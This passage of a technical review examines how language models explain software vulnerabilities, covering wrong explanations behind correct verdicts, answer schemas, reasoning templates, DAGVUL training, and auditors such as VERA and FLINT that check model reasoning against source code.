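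An earlier version of the paper, *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, includes counts for 48 short, hand-written programs. Across many prompts, GPT-4 gave 612 correct answers with correct reasons and 14 with wrong reasons, so about 2% of its correct answers had wrong reasons. The share was between 6% and 8% for the four other models in the main results.

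These rates are far below 30.3%, even though the models were older. The difference probably comes from the programs. The easy ones had a single function of fewer than 30 lines, and the prompts asked about a particular type of weakness, so a model that suspected a flaw had few places to locate it. In real functions, there are many more possible wrong answers. The low rates also show that the problem is hard to see on small examples, which people tend to use when they try out a new tool.

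### Results for newer models

In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) tested three newer models on 100 flaws in real Python projects. They call a correct warning with a wrong explanation a "lucky hit". In one setting, the model read only the function in question, and in the other it could direct a smaller model to search the whole project for relevant code. GPT-4.1 checked each explanation against the CVE entry and the fix, and its judgments matched those of two security researchers on 96% and 94% of 50 sample cases.

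The table gives the number of flaws that each model explained correctly, out of those it flagged.

| Model | Function only | With access to the project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 31 of 42 | 36 of 53 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29 of 54 | 32 of 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23 of 39 | 36 of 80 |

Between 26% and 55% of the correct warnings came with a wrong explanation. With access to the project, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 41 more flaws, but the number it explained correctly rose by only 13. Judged by recall alone, it would seem to have become twice as good. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer flaws than DeepSeek-V3.2 in this setting but explained just as many correctly, so its warnings would waste less of a reviewer's time.

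Wrong explanations often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the real flaw was. This phrase is true of so much code that it is hard to refute, and it gives a developer little to act on. The models did worst on flaws where a protection was missing. With project access, they judged both versions correctly for at most 20% of the access-control pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for about 70% of the pairs in two types of injection flaw. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

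In one access-control flaw, a function for publishing draft records did check permissions, so it looked protected. But it checked only whether the user could publish in general, not whether they could publish that particular draft. By default, the general check allowed anyone. The evidence was in other files, where similar functions passed the draft to the check. An explanation that mentioned only "validation" would not have helped a developer find this mistake.

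In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report much better results. They scored explanations by hand for 251 vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of cases. An explanation got full marks for correctness only if it gave the right vulnerability type, location and root cause.

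This is evidence that a current small model can explain many known flaws, but the test had no patched functions. A model that called everything vulnerable would have had perfect recall, and Haiku 4.5 flagged 97.6% of the functions when it saw only their code. The results therefore don't show whether it would have given equally confident explanations for safe code. The grading may also have been more lenient than in Lu and colleagues' study, which compared explanations with a longer diagnosis that traced how the flaw arises. Lira and colleagues used the CVE's type, affected lines and patch description.

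There is still no settled way to grade a partly correct explanation. *ChainVul* (2026) breaks each root cause into a chain of the relevant statements and the conditions that trigger the flaw, then compares the model's answer with that chain. According to the paper's conclusion, this makes evaluation about 30% more faithful. Such a method could distinguish an explanation that names the right line but the wrong trigger from one that names the wrong line. The first would be much more useful to a developer.

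Agents that can look up code may give better explanations. In a smaller test on 114 code samples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reasoning F1 of 69.6% with a simple prompt. In an exploratory run, Lu and colleagues measured 78.5% for Claude Code and 81.4% for OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that can search a project. *ChainVul* suggests that this kind of access mainly helps weaker models. The newest models with published error rates in these studies are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and the experts gave neither model access to the rest of the project. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better when working as agents, but none of these studies measured how often their correct verdicts have wrong explanations.

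## Requiring the reasoning in a fixed form

Lu and colleagues required a fixed format with separate fields for the verdict and the root cause, yet 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong cause. Developers call this kind of format "structured output", but they use the term for three different things:

- An answer schema fixes the fields of the final answer, such as a verdict, a location and a root cause.
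- A reasoning template is part of the prompt and lists the steps that the model must write out before it answers.
- Structured training changes the model itself, by rewarding it for reasoning in a particular form.

### What an answer schema guarantees

Most answer schemas use JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, a model with an enforced schema will not leave out a required field or enter a value that isn't on the permitted list. *ClaimDB* (2026) explains one common way to enforce a schema. The model chooses one token at a time, and software converts the schema into a grammar and blocks every token that the grammar does not allow at that point. If the verdict field accepts only "vulnerable" and "safe", the model cannot write anything else there.

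This software does not read the code under review, so it accepts a false root cause as readily as a true one. In the study by Shahriar and colleagues, GPT 5.2 produced a valid record, with a verdict, a location and an explanation, for a dangling pointer that did not exist.

A short list of permitted values can also hide uncertainty. In *ClaimDB*, each answer must be one of three labels, so a model that guesses among them can expect to get about 33% right. If the only labels were "vulnerable" and "safe", guessing would get about half right on an even mix. A security schema should therefore include a value such as "not enough information".

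Tests outside security have found that output in a valid format can still have the wrong content. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that process orders, GPT-OSS 120B always returned a valid record when a schema was enforced, but the content was right only 81.3% of the time. It did about as well (83.0%) when the prompt only asked for the format. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, also returned only valid records, but only 2.0% were right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that the best model filled in only 83.0% of values correctly when working from text.

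Enforcing a format can make errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcement shifted small models' errors towards wrong answers in a valid format. A program can detect a malformed record and ask the model to try again, but it will pass a well-formed false explanation on to the reviewer.

### A template for the reasoning

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) found that coding agents reasoned about what code does in 66.95% of their attempts to fix reported problems, and describes this reasoning as spontaneous rather than systematic. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Ugare and Chandra of Meta use a template to require it. They call their method semi-formal reasoning because the agent writes in ordinary language but sets out its argument like a proof.

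In their main test, an agent compared two patches (code changes) for the same bug and had to predict whether the project's tests would give the same results with both. The agent could search the project and read the tests, but could not run either. The template required four parts:

1. **Premises:** what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. **Traces:** whether each test would pass with each patch, and the path through the code that leads to that result.
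3. **Counterexample:** a test whose result differs between the patches, or a reason why there is no such test.
4. **Conclusion:** whether the patches are equivalent, based on the results above.

One pair of patches came from Django, a Python framework for building websites. As a user reported in *dateformat.y() doesn't support years < 1000*, Django mishandled early years when asked for a two-digit year. The patches replaced the faulty line in different ways, simplified here so that `year` stands for the date's year:

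```python
# Patch 1
return format(year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2
return '%02d' % (year % 100)
```

With a minimal prompt, the agent worked through the year 476. It reasoned that Patch 1 pads the year to "0476" and keeps the last two characters, "76", and that Patch 2 divides by 100 and keeps the remainder, also 76. It concluded that the patches were equivalent, which would be correct if `format` were Python's built-in function.

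With the template, the agent had to trace the call, so it looked up the definition. It found that line 340 of the same file defines another function called `format`. Python looks for a name in the current function, then in the file, and then among its built-in functions, so Patch 1 calls Django's version. That version expects a date and interprets the "d" in "04d" as the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so Patch 1 causes an error and fails the test, while Patch 2 passes.

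The first answer relied on the function's name, like Granite-20B's summary of getJobID.

### What the template improved

Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches they had chosen for difficulty, including pairs that looked alike but gave different results. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took about 28 steps per pair instead of 10.

The published percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, Opus wrongly called 7 equivalent pairs different, down from 22, and missed 12 real differences, down from 15. Most of the improvement was in avoiding false alarms. Security reviewers usually worry more about missed differences, and the evidence that the template reduces those is much weaker.

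In a second test, the agent compared 200 patches written by an AI system with the projects' own fixes. With the template, Opus improved from 87.0% to 93.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 84.5% to 91.5%, but they took about twice as many steps. Opus scored 87.5% in a single call that included the full contents of the changed files, so exploring the project helped it only when the template required it to trace the code.

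In another experiment, which was closer to finding a root cause, the agent read a failing test and had to locate the faulty lines. In one bug from Mockito, a Java testing library, a method called itself until the program crashed. With the minimal prompt, the agent blamed that method. With the template, it traced the problem to the real fault, earlier code that had overwritten an entry in a table.

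However, the average gain on this task was small. Opus's top five guesses included every faulty location for 47.8% of the 90 bugs with the template and 43.3% without it, a difference of four bugs. Sonnet did slightly worse with the template, at 30.0% compared with 31.1%.

The smallest test used the 15 questions in *RubberDuckBench* (2026) about how code in real projects behaves. Opus rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet barely changed, from 84.2% to 84.8%. Each question is worth 6.7 points, so Opus's gain is little more than one question.

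One question was whether a program needed to check for a missing folder name. Using the template, Opus traced five functions, found that the name could be empty and concluded that the check was necessary. This was wrong because later code already handles an empty name, which Opus missed. The five traced functions would still make the answer look thorough to a reviewer.

### What the template leaves unchecked

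Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers in the patch tests, because judging each step would have required experts. They acknowledge that an agent can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The 93.0% score therefore doesn't measure how many of the written arguments were sound.

Ugare and Chandra also write that with the template an agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their own analysis of the errors shows that it can. Sometimes the agent filled in a trace without following the code all the way. When the source code of an outside library was unavailable, it guessed what functions did from their names. In other cases it noticed a real difference and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant. The agent must give evidence to fill in the template, but nothing checks what it writes in each part. Ugare and Chandra leave testing the template on security flaws to future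 work.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which fixed rules draw the final conclusion instead of the model. Agents must cite specific places in the code. Separate agents then predict what each program will do, without seeing each other's predictions. The rules compare the evidence and can leave the question undecided. The system examined 331 patches that had passed their tests and reported 109 differences in behaviour. Running the code confirmed 94 of them, which is good precision (86%) but does not show how many differences the system missed.

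### Training a model to cite its steps

Lu and colleagues' training method, DAGVUL, is named after the directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. In DAGVUL, each point is a reasoning step and each arrow runs from a step to one that depends on it.

Each step is one of three types. A code fact records something directly visible in the code, such as the size of a buffer. An inference combines earlier steps. A conclusion states either that the flaw is real, with the path an attacker would use, or that a particular protection makes the code safe. Each inference or conclusion must cite by number the earlier steps it relies on and name the kind of analysis it uses, such as following a value through the program.

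Ullah and colleagues' program that replaces special characters can illustrate the format. A chain for it might read:

- **Step 1 (code fact):** The program rejects any text of 32 characters or more.
- **Step 2 (code fact):** The buffer has room for each character to grow to four.
- **Step 3 (code fact):** The program replaces each ampersand with five characters.
- **Step 4 (inference from Steps 1, 2 and 3):** A text of 31 ampersands passes the length check and grows to 155 characters, which is too long for the buffer.
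- **Step 5 (conclusion from Step 4):** The program can write past the end of the buffer.

Lu and colleagues call a chain closed if every path that starts from a code fact ends in a conclusion. If no later step cited Step 1, the chain would not be closed.

To create training examples, they had DeepSeek-R1 write explanations of known flaws and patches and convert them into graphs. Ordinary software removed steps that led nowhere and discarded examples with unsupported inferences. This left 8,157 examples, which they used to teach small models the format. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from their scores. The score was

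R = w₁C + w₂F

where C records whether the chain is closed, F records whether the conclusion matches the known answer, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. A fixed rule determines C, while DeepSeek-R1 judges F.

### How much the training helped

Lu and colleagues tested DAGVUL on 114 pieces of code and report an average gain of 13.3% in reasoning F1, the score that also requires the right cause. Their detailed scores show that the gain is in percentage points, averaged over two small models, two prompts and eight alternative methods. Individual gains range from about 4 to 27 points.

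The table compares reasoning F1 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a prompt that asks for the graph format, and DAGVUL's full training.

| Model | Prompt | Step by step | Graph format, no training | DAGVUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 65.67 | 60.38 | 70.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | Naming the weakness | 63.93 | 67.63 | 77.50 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | Basic | 39.58 | 35.90 | 61.05 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | Naming the weakness | 51.67 | 51.56 | 78.90 |
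| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Basic | 70.69 | 74.58 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Naming the weakness | 71.07 | 68.38 | – |

Without training, the graph format lowered four of the six scores, so the format alone does not explain DAGVUL's results. Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to explain them either. When Lu and colleagues used it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the small models scored 4 to 15 points lower than with DAGVUL.

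The small Llama model scored 78.90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score with the same prompt was 76.11%, reached when the prompt also included similar flaws and their causes. On 114 samples, this difference is only a few answers. The small model's lead also depends on the prompt naming the right type of weakness. With the basic prompt, the same Llama model scored 61.05% and Sonnet scored 74.58%.

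DAGVUL also made the models more cautious. The figures for Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt imply that, with DAGVUL, it correctly explained 33 of 57 flaws and raised 3 false alarms. After simpler training on step-by-step explanations, the same model explained 49 flaws but raised 46 false alarms. Developers would much prefer DAGVUL's reports, but those reports would leave out 24 of the 57 flaws.

### Choosing what to reward

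Rewarding only the verdict gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound analysis. More detailed targets can also give credit to a faulty analysis. *From SFT to RL* (2026) notes that many answers name the right type of flaw but the wrong location, and that even an answer with the right location may give the wrong root cause.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Graph Is the Verifier* how a reward for evidence can help. They trained a small model to search a map of a project's code in which every element has a number. The model had to list the elements that supported its verdict. The reward depended 60% on the verdict, 20% on the type of flaw and 20% on how well the cited elements matched those that Claude Opus 4.7 had cited for the same function.

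When the reward covered only the verdict, the model called both the vulnerable and the patched version vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. Adding the evidence part of the reward raised the share of pairs the model judged correctly from 28.9% to 37.8%, the largest gain from any part. The absolute score is still low. A matching citation shows only that the model pointed to the same code as Opus, and the model could still misunderstand that code.

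### What a well-formed chain proves

A closed chain shows which steps the conclusion depends on, but not whether those steps are true. If Step 1 in the earlier example were codechat-bison's claim that the program never checks the length of its input, later steps could still cite it and reach the verdict "vulnerable", and the chain would be closed. During training, the judge could penalise the wrong cause because the right one was known, but in a real review nobody knows the right cause yet.

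Many chains failed even the test for form. With training, the share of closed chains rose from 32.90% to 73.25% for Qwen3-8B and from 44.74% to 67.99% for the Llama model. A tool could at least reject the unclosed chains automatically, since checking the form doesn't require the right answer.

A step may also be true but fail to support the next one. Wang and colleagues measured this with their software-checked equivalence proofs. Five models gave the right verdict 90.6% of the time when they could argue freely, but only 56.4% of their first proofs passed. Some of the failures were formatting errors. But in 161 of GPT-6 Luna's first proofs, all the assumed claims were valid, and 23 of these proofs (14.3%) still contained a false link. Usually, what Luna had established about one part of the program did not meet the conditions for its next claim.

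Asking the model to check its own claims would catch most false ones, but the models wrongly accepted 27 of the 411 claims (6.6%) that the software had refuted. When the software reported errors and the models could revise their proofs, the share of proofs that passed rose to 79.7%. Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%. The programs were short and used two small languages with exact rules, so similar checks would be much harder for ordinary software. For security explanations, *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* proposes VERA, which records reasoning steps in a form that software can compare with the source code.

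### Choosing by cost and risk

An answer schema takes very little effort to add and makes reports easy to sort, so it suits any tool that passes its results to other software. The reviewer should still treat the root-cause field as an unchecked claim.

A reasoning template takes two to three times as many steps, but it needs no training, and a team can keep using it after switching models. The extra steps are easiest to justify where an error would do serious harm, for example before closing a warning about a login system as a false alarm. For thousands of low-risk alerts, it may be better to run a quick check first and use the template only for the uncertain cases. Since the gains varied between models, a team should test the template on flaws it already understands.

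Training takes the most resources, because it requires thousands of examples with known causes and the hardware to train on them. It could suit an organisation that scans a lot of code and has to run a small model on its own machines. Otherwise, an existing coding agent may be better. In Lu and colleagues' exploratory run, Claude Code and Codex both scored higher than the better DAGVUL model with the same basic prompt. DAGVUL's low recall also makes it a poor choice as the only filter if missing a flaw would be worse than investigating a false alarm.

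## Auditing a structured explanation against the source code

A well-formed chain of reasoning can depend on a false step, so the steps need checking against the code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* introduces VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), which does this mostly with ordinary software. A model first writes its explanation as a structured record. VERA then compares the record with the code slice the model received and checks whether the parts of the record agree with each other. It doesn't require the correct answer in advance, so a reviewer could use it on code that nobody has analysed before.

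### A use-after-free in the wrong place

The paper's running example is a function called evict_entry, slightly simplified here. It removes an entry from a cache (a store of data kept for reuse) and writes the entry's name to a log.

```c
 1  void cache_remove(cache_t *cache, int key) {
 2      /* removes key from index only */ ...
 3  }
 4
 5  void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
 6      entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
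 7      if (!e) return;
 8      cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
 9      if (--e->refs == 0) {
10          free(e->name);
11          free(e);
12      }
13      audit_log(e->name);
14  }
```

The field `refs` is the entry's reference count. Line 9 lowers it by one, and if it reaches zero, lines 10 and 11 free the name and the entry. Line 13 then reads the freed name, which is a use-after-free.

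A model correctly called this function vulnerable and named the right type of flaw, but it put the flaw on line 9. The outdated comment on line 8 suggests that cache_remove frees the entry, but cache_remove only removes a key from an index. The model relied on the comment and concluded that line 9 reads freed memory. A developer who trusted this explanation might move line 8 below the test of `refs` and leave the real flaw on line 13 unfixed.

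When a second model judged the explanation as ordinary prose, the stale comment misled it too, and it missed the error. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) lists six possible sources of bias in LLM judges of code, including comments that misdescribe a program's task.

### Rules for allocated and freed memory

A few rules make this explanation checkable. In VERA's definitions, a block of memory is always in one of three states. It starts as NULL, becomes ALLOC when the program allocates it, and becomes FREED when the program frees it. Two pointers to the same block are called aliases, and they share its state. Three types of flaw follow from these rules:

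- **Use-after-free:** the program accesses a block that is FREED.
- **Double free:** the program frees a block that is already FREED.
- **Memory leak:** the program loses its last pointer to a block that is still ALLOC.

Applying the rules to evict_entry shows where the model went wrong.

| Line | Operation | Actual state of e | State according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Look up the entry | ALLOC | ALLOC |
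| 8 | Call cache_remove | ALLOC | FREED |
| 9 | Read `e->refs` | ALLOC | FREED, so use-after-free |
| 10–11 | Free the name and the entry | FREED | Not recorded |
| 13 | Read `e->name` | FREED, so use-after-free | Not recorded |

### The four blocks of the record

VERA requires the model to write its analysis in four linked blocks. For evict_entry, they contained the following:

- **Scope:** the pointers, their starting states and the operations on them. The model listed the pointer e and three operations, in which cache_lookup allocates it, cache_remove frees it and the program reads `e->refs`.
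- **State trace:** the possible paths through the code, and each change of state along them. The model recorded that cache_remove changes e from ALLOC to FREED on the path where e is not NULL.
- **Property check:** whether the trace breaks the rule for each type of flaw. The model marked use-after-free as present.
- **Verdict:** "vulnerable", citing use-after-free.

The record puts the claim about cache_remove in a named field, so software can look for the matching operation in the code. In prose, a reader could take the same claim as background.

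### Which checks catch the error

VERA runs eight checks. The ones that use software rely on Tree-sitter, a parser that can read code without compiling it.

| Check | What it tests | Done by | Error found in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the record list the same pointers and memory operations as the code? | Software | Leaves out lines 10, 11 and 13 |
| Assumptions | Does any claim depend on something the code doesn't show? | Model | Nothing shows that cache_remove frees e |
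| Paths | Does the trace mention only paths that the record declares? | Software | – |
| Dead code | Does the trace rely on code that can never run, such as `if (0)`? | Software | – |
| Trace coverage | Does the trace include every listed operation on the pointers it follows? | Software | – |
| State changes | Does each change obey the rules and follow the order of the code? | Software | cache_remove does not change e to FREED |
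| Aliases | Do pointers to the same block share its state? | Model | – |
| Verdict | Does the verdict follow from the trace and the property check? | Software, plus a model for the written reasons | – |

The verdict check passes here because reading a FREED block would be a use-after-free. The record is internally consistent but wrong about the code. The trace coverage check also passes, because it compares the trace with the record's own list of operations, and the model had left the real calls to `free` off that list.

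VERA reports a major error if any check fails and a minor one if there are only warnings. A warning means VERA could not settle a claim, for example because the slice leaves out the body of a function. The evict_entry record has major errors even though its verdict is correct.

### Tests with injected errors

To test the checks on records with known errors, the researchers took records that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, preferring ones in which VERA found no problem, and damaged them automatically in 13 ways. For example, they added a variable that didn't exist, deleted a step from the trace or reversed the verdict. This produced 2,768 damaged records covering five weaknesses in C and C++ code, namely use-after-free, null-pointer errors, double frees, memory leaks and unreleased resources.

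For comparison, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large each judged the same records by answering the same eight questions without help from software. The table gives each check's recall on the injected errors as a range across the five weaknesses.

| Check | VERA | GPT-4.1 alone | DeepSeek alone | Mistral alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 1.00 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.42–0.64 | 0.99–1.00 |
| State changes | 1.00 | 0.00–0.50 | 0.62–0.91 | 1.00 |
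| Verdict | 1.00 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.75–0.94 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Dead code | 0.44–0.91 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.22–0.55 | 1.00 |
| Trace coverage | 0.59–0.71 | 0.10–0.44 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Scope | 0.53–0.68 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.98–1.00 |

The highest false-alarm rate for VERA's software was 5%, for state changes in one type of weakness, and most rates were zero. The researchers accepted low recall in the scope check to keep false alarms rare. They treat an operation that the parser cannot confirm, such as one hidden inside another function, as grounds only for a warning.

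The text of *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* reports 91.5% recall for VERA on trace coverage, but the paper's table has no figure above 0.71 for that check. The table's range is safer to use.

The paper also concludes that VERA matches or beats an LLM judge on every check done mainly by software. That holds for GPT-4.1 on most checks, but not for Mistral, which caught nearly all the scope and trace coverage errors with false alarms of at most 2%. Mistral's false alarm rates were higher on other checks, at 9–26% for paths, 15–22% for dead code and 14–19% for verdicts. A team might therefore get better results by using software to check paths and verdicts and a strong model to look for missing operations, although nobody has tested that combination.

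The results of the two checks that VERA leaves to a model depend heavily on the model used. Recall for unsupported assumptions was 0.20–0.47 with GPT-4.1, 0.41–0.55 with DeepSeek and 0.90–1.00 with Mistral. Recall for aliases ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, probably based on very few cases, since most of the figures are multiples of a quarter or a sixth. The researchers consider neither check reliable and left both out of their later analysis. Their unreliability matters less for evict_entry because the scope and state-change checks also catch the error.

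A perfect score can also mean that the test was easy. One injected error made the trace refer to a path that the record never declared, which software can find by looking up a name in a list. Real path errors are usually vaguely stated conditions, which made up about 91% of the path errors that the three judge models named in 3,000 undamaged records. As the paper describes it, the path check does not compare conditions with the code, so a model could declare a path with the wrong condition and still pass.

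### Errors behind right and wrong verdicts

The researchers then ran the software checks on undamaged records from six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Five produced a usable record at least 97% of the time. The sixth, a small model called Nemotron 3 Nano, did so only 75% of the time.

If sound reasoning produced the correct verdicts, their records should contain fewer errors. They did not.

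| Check | Records failing, correct verdict | Records failing, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
| Trace coverage | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

This agrees with the researchers' hand audit of free-form explanations, where correct verdicts were about as common as chance would produce. But the rates may also be similar because the scope check counts any missing memory operation, even one unrelated to the flaw, and a model can omit such an operation and still explain the flaw correctly. In these figures, the errors don't predict whether a verdict is right, but some affected explanations may still have identified the cause correctly.

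Some contradictions were obvious. In a record for the kernel function disk_seqf_stop, Claude Sonnet 5 set a pointer to NULL, used it in the next step, and reported no null-pointer error. The verdict check caught this, but an LLM judge passed the analysis and praised it for tracing all the relevant paths.

The models also shared some mistakes. Among the 1,468 functions that all six models judged, every model called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable and missed real flaws in the same 37 others. A vote among the six would not have corrected any of these errors. The researchers suggest that the models react to code that looks dangerous and then invent a trace to justify the warning. In 57% of 777 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, both versions failed the verdict check, which fits this view. However, the two versions are often nearly identical, so some shared errors are expected.

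VERA found an error in the reasoning for 98% of the 103 safe functions, but it is a poor filter for false alarms because it finds errors in most records. Figures from another of the paper's comparisons imply that it flagged at least 91% of the records there. A team that discarded every report with a major error would lose nearly all its reports, including most of the correct ones. VERA is more useful for helping a reviewer choose which claim to examine, such as the supposed free on line 8.

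The paper reports that an LLM judge reading free-form explanations missed 86.8% of the cases in which VERA found an error. This figure needs care because it counts every VERA flag as a real error, and no person checked the flags. According to the description of the experiment, VERA also read a separate record, so the explanation given to the judge may not have contained the same error. The paper's table of agreement between the two methods implies a miss rate of at most 59% to 78%, depending on the judge model.

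### Why LLM judges miss absent steps

The worst errors in the evict_entry record are omissions, the kind of error that Nirujan and colleagues' detectors mostly missed in bug-report summaries.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this weakness in medicine, where software drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation and an LLM judge compares the notes with the transcript. They removed one fact from each of 293 notes and added or altered one in 202 others, then tested whether each judge scored the flawed note below the correct version. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored lower for 79–94% of the additions and alterations but only 50–63% of the omissions (counting a tie as half). Chance would give 50%.

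The proposed explanation is that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Rewording the prompt and asking several times did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but still missed most of the notes with omissions. Depending on the version, this method caught 25% or 37% of them and wrongly flagged 3% or 6% of the correct notes.

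VERA's scope check works on the same principle. This approach suits code better than conversation, because a parser can list explicit calls to `free` without using a model.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in models asked to write and review answer keys. The models detected planted extra entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. But they were almost always right when they wrote a small program to decide which entries belong, instead of listing the entries themselves. So where a short rule exists, as it does for freed memory, it makes sense to let software apply it.

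A judge may also fill a gap in the reasoning without noticing. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model had to derive a conclusion from two facts and a rule connecting them, but it left out the rule. Several LLM judges accepted the derivation, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves, while a formal verifier rejected it. This is a serious problem in security review because the omitted step may be the one that fails.

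A judge can be right to pass an incomplete argument. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions to maths problems, and language-model judges still passed 78–99% of them. But the judges' task was to decide whether the answer followed, and a reader could sometimes infer the deleted step. The judges were also small models, with at most 26 billion parameters.

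Mistral's results in the VERA tests suggest that the weakness depends on how the task is presented. Mistral found 94–100% of the trace coverage errors when it had a structured record and a specific question about coverage. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the format, whether software or a model does the checking.

### False reassurance and false agreement

LLM judges are also too ready to accept a reason why code is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models judge code accompanied by notes from a static analysis tool, some of which were false. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them much more often than false assurances.

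Asking a model to verify each note in a separate call, and then showing it which notes had failed, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant for a second model. These results modestly support VERA's approach of checking one claim at a time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real bug in an Android driver that a nearby check only appeared to prevent. A negative number supplied by a user could become a positive limit and cause an overflow. A model that relied on the check would dismiss the warning. Every model tested discarded some confirmed bugs when filtering warnings.

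Adding more reviewers may not help if they share the same mistaken belief. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used more than 80 AI agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL. Ten of them, including a stronger model that acted as arbiter, confirmed a supposed "padding oracle", a flaw in which a program's responses help an attacker decrypt a message piece by piece. A test that ran the code showed that they were wrong. They had assumed that correctly formatted padding meant the program had recovered the real key, which is true only of the original message. When an attacker alters the message, the program gets a wrong key and fails just as it does with bad padding, so the attacker learns nothing.

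Agents can also agree to reject a real flaw. In the same project, they unanimously rejected an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file. Agarwal later had an agent look for other ways to trigger it, and it found one that needed only 4.8 KB. The flaw is now CVE-2026-41254. These are individual cases from one person's project and don't give an error rate, but they are consistent with the finding that six different models all flagged the same 103 safe functions.

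Judges do much better with an answer key, such as the known root causes that Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5, but a reviewer of new code doesn't have one. GPT-5 also judged only the root cause, so an explanation could pass even if another step was false.

### What access-control flaws would need

VERA's rules about memory apply to every C program, so its developers had to write them only once. To cover another type of weakness, they would have to define its states, the operations that change them and the condition that counts as a violation. This should work well for resources a program opens and closes, such as files and network connections. VERA already covers some of these, but it analyzes only a slice of the code and cannot confirm that code outside the slice releases a resource.

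No single access control rule fits every application. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web application that returns any invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number. This is a flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct if invoices are shared documents. The necessary check could also be in another file, so a slice cannot show that the application lacks it.

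An auditor would therefore need a source for the intended rule and a way to cover all the code that might enforce it. ABSENTIA, a system by Duarte and colleagues, uses AI agents to map every route (an address at which the application accepts requests). For each route, an agent works out what the code is supposed to guarantee and tries to construct a request that breaks that guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of 30 known flaws, and for 17 of them it correctly did not flag the repaired version. An agent using the same model without this procedure found 3, and the static analysis tools CodeQL and Semgrep found none. An LLM verifier confirmed 51% of ABSENTIA's reports, but the reliability of that figure depends on the verifier's accuracy.

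*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents FLINT, which is closer to VERA. A model writes an "authorization certificate" for each point where a request enters the application. The certificate lists the stored objects that the request can select, each access to them, and each check that limits who may make the access. The model must copy the relevant line of code for every entry, and it gives no verdict.

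Software then decides whether each access is protected. A valid check must concern the user who made the request and the object that the code accesses. It must also stop the request if the check fails. Finally, it must be strong enough for the operation, so a check for permission to read isn't enough to protect a deletion. FLINT accepts the model's claim that an access needs protection without verifying it, but counts a protection only if the software can verify it. This difference is meant to guard against the false reassurance that misled the models in Liu and Gao's study.

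Yang and colleagues found a good example in a business-intelligence platform. Users can create access tokens, which let other programs log in on their behalf. Before deleting a token, the code checks whether the current user may delete a token belonging to a given owner, and blocks the deletion if not. But it fills in the current user as the owner without looking up who owns the token. Every user therefore passes the check, and any user who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete it.

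The model reported no flaws when asked to find them in this code, and it cited the useless check when asked what restricted the deletion. FLINT traced the source of each value in the check, found that none came from the stored token, and rejected the check.

On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone. It also found 112 previously unknown flaws in open-source applications. Yang and colleagues tested it with 2,926 fabricated claims about checks, and none caused it to clear an access known to be unprotected. But the guarantee covers only accesses listed in the certificate, so an access that the model leaves out could still go undetected.

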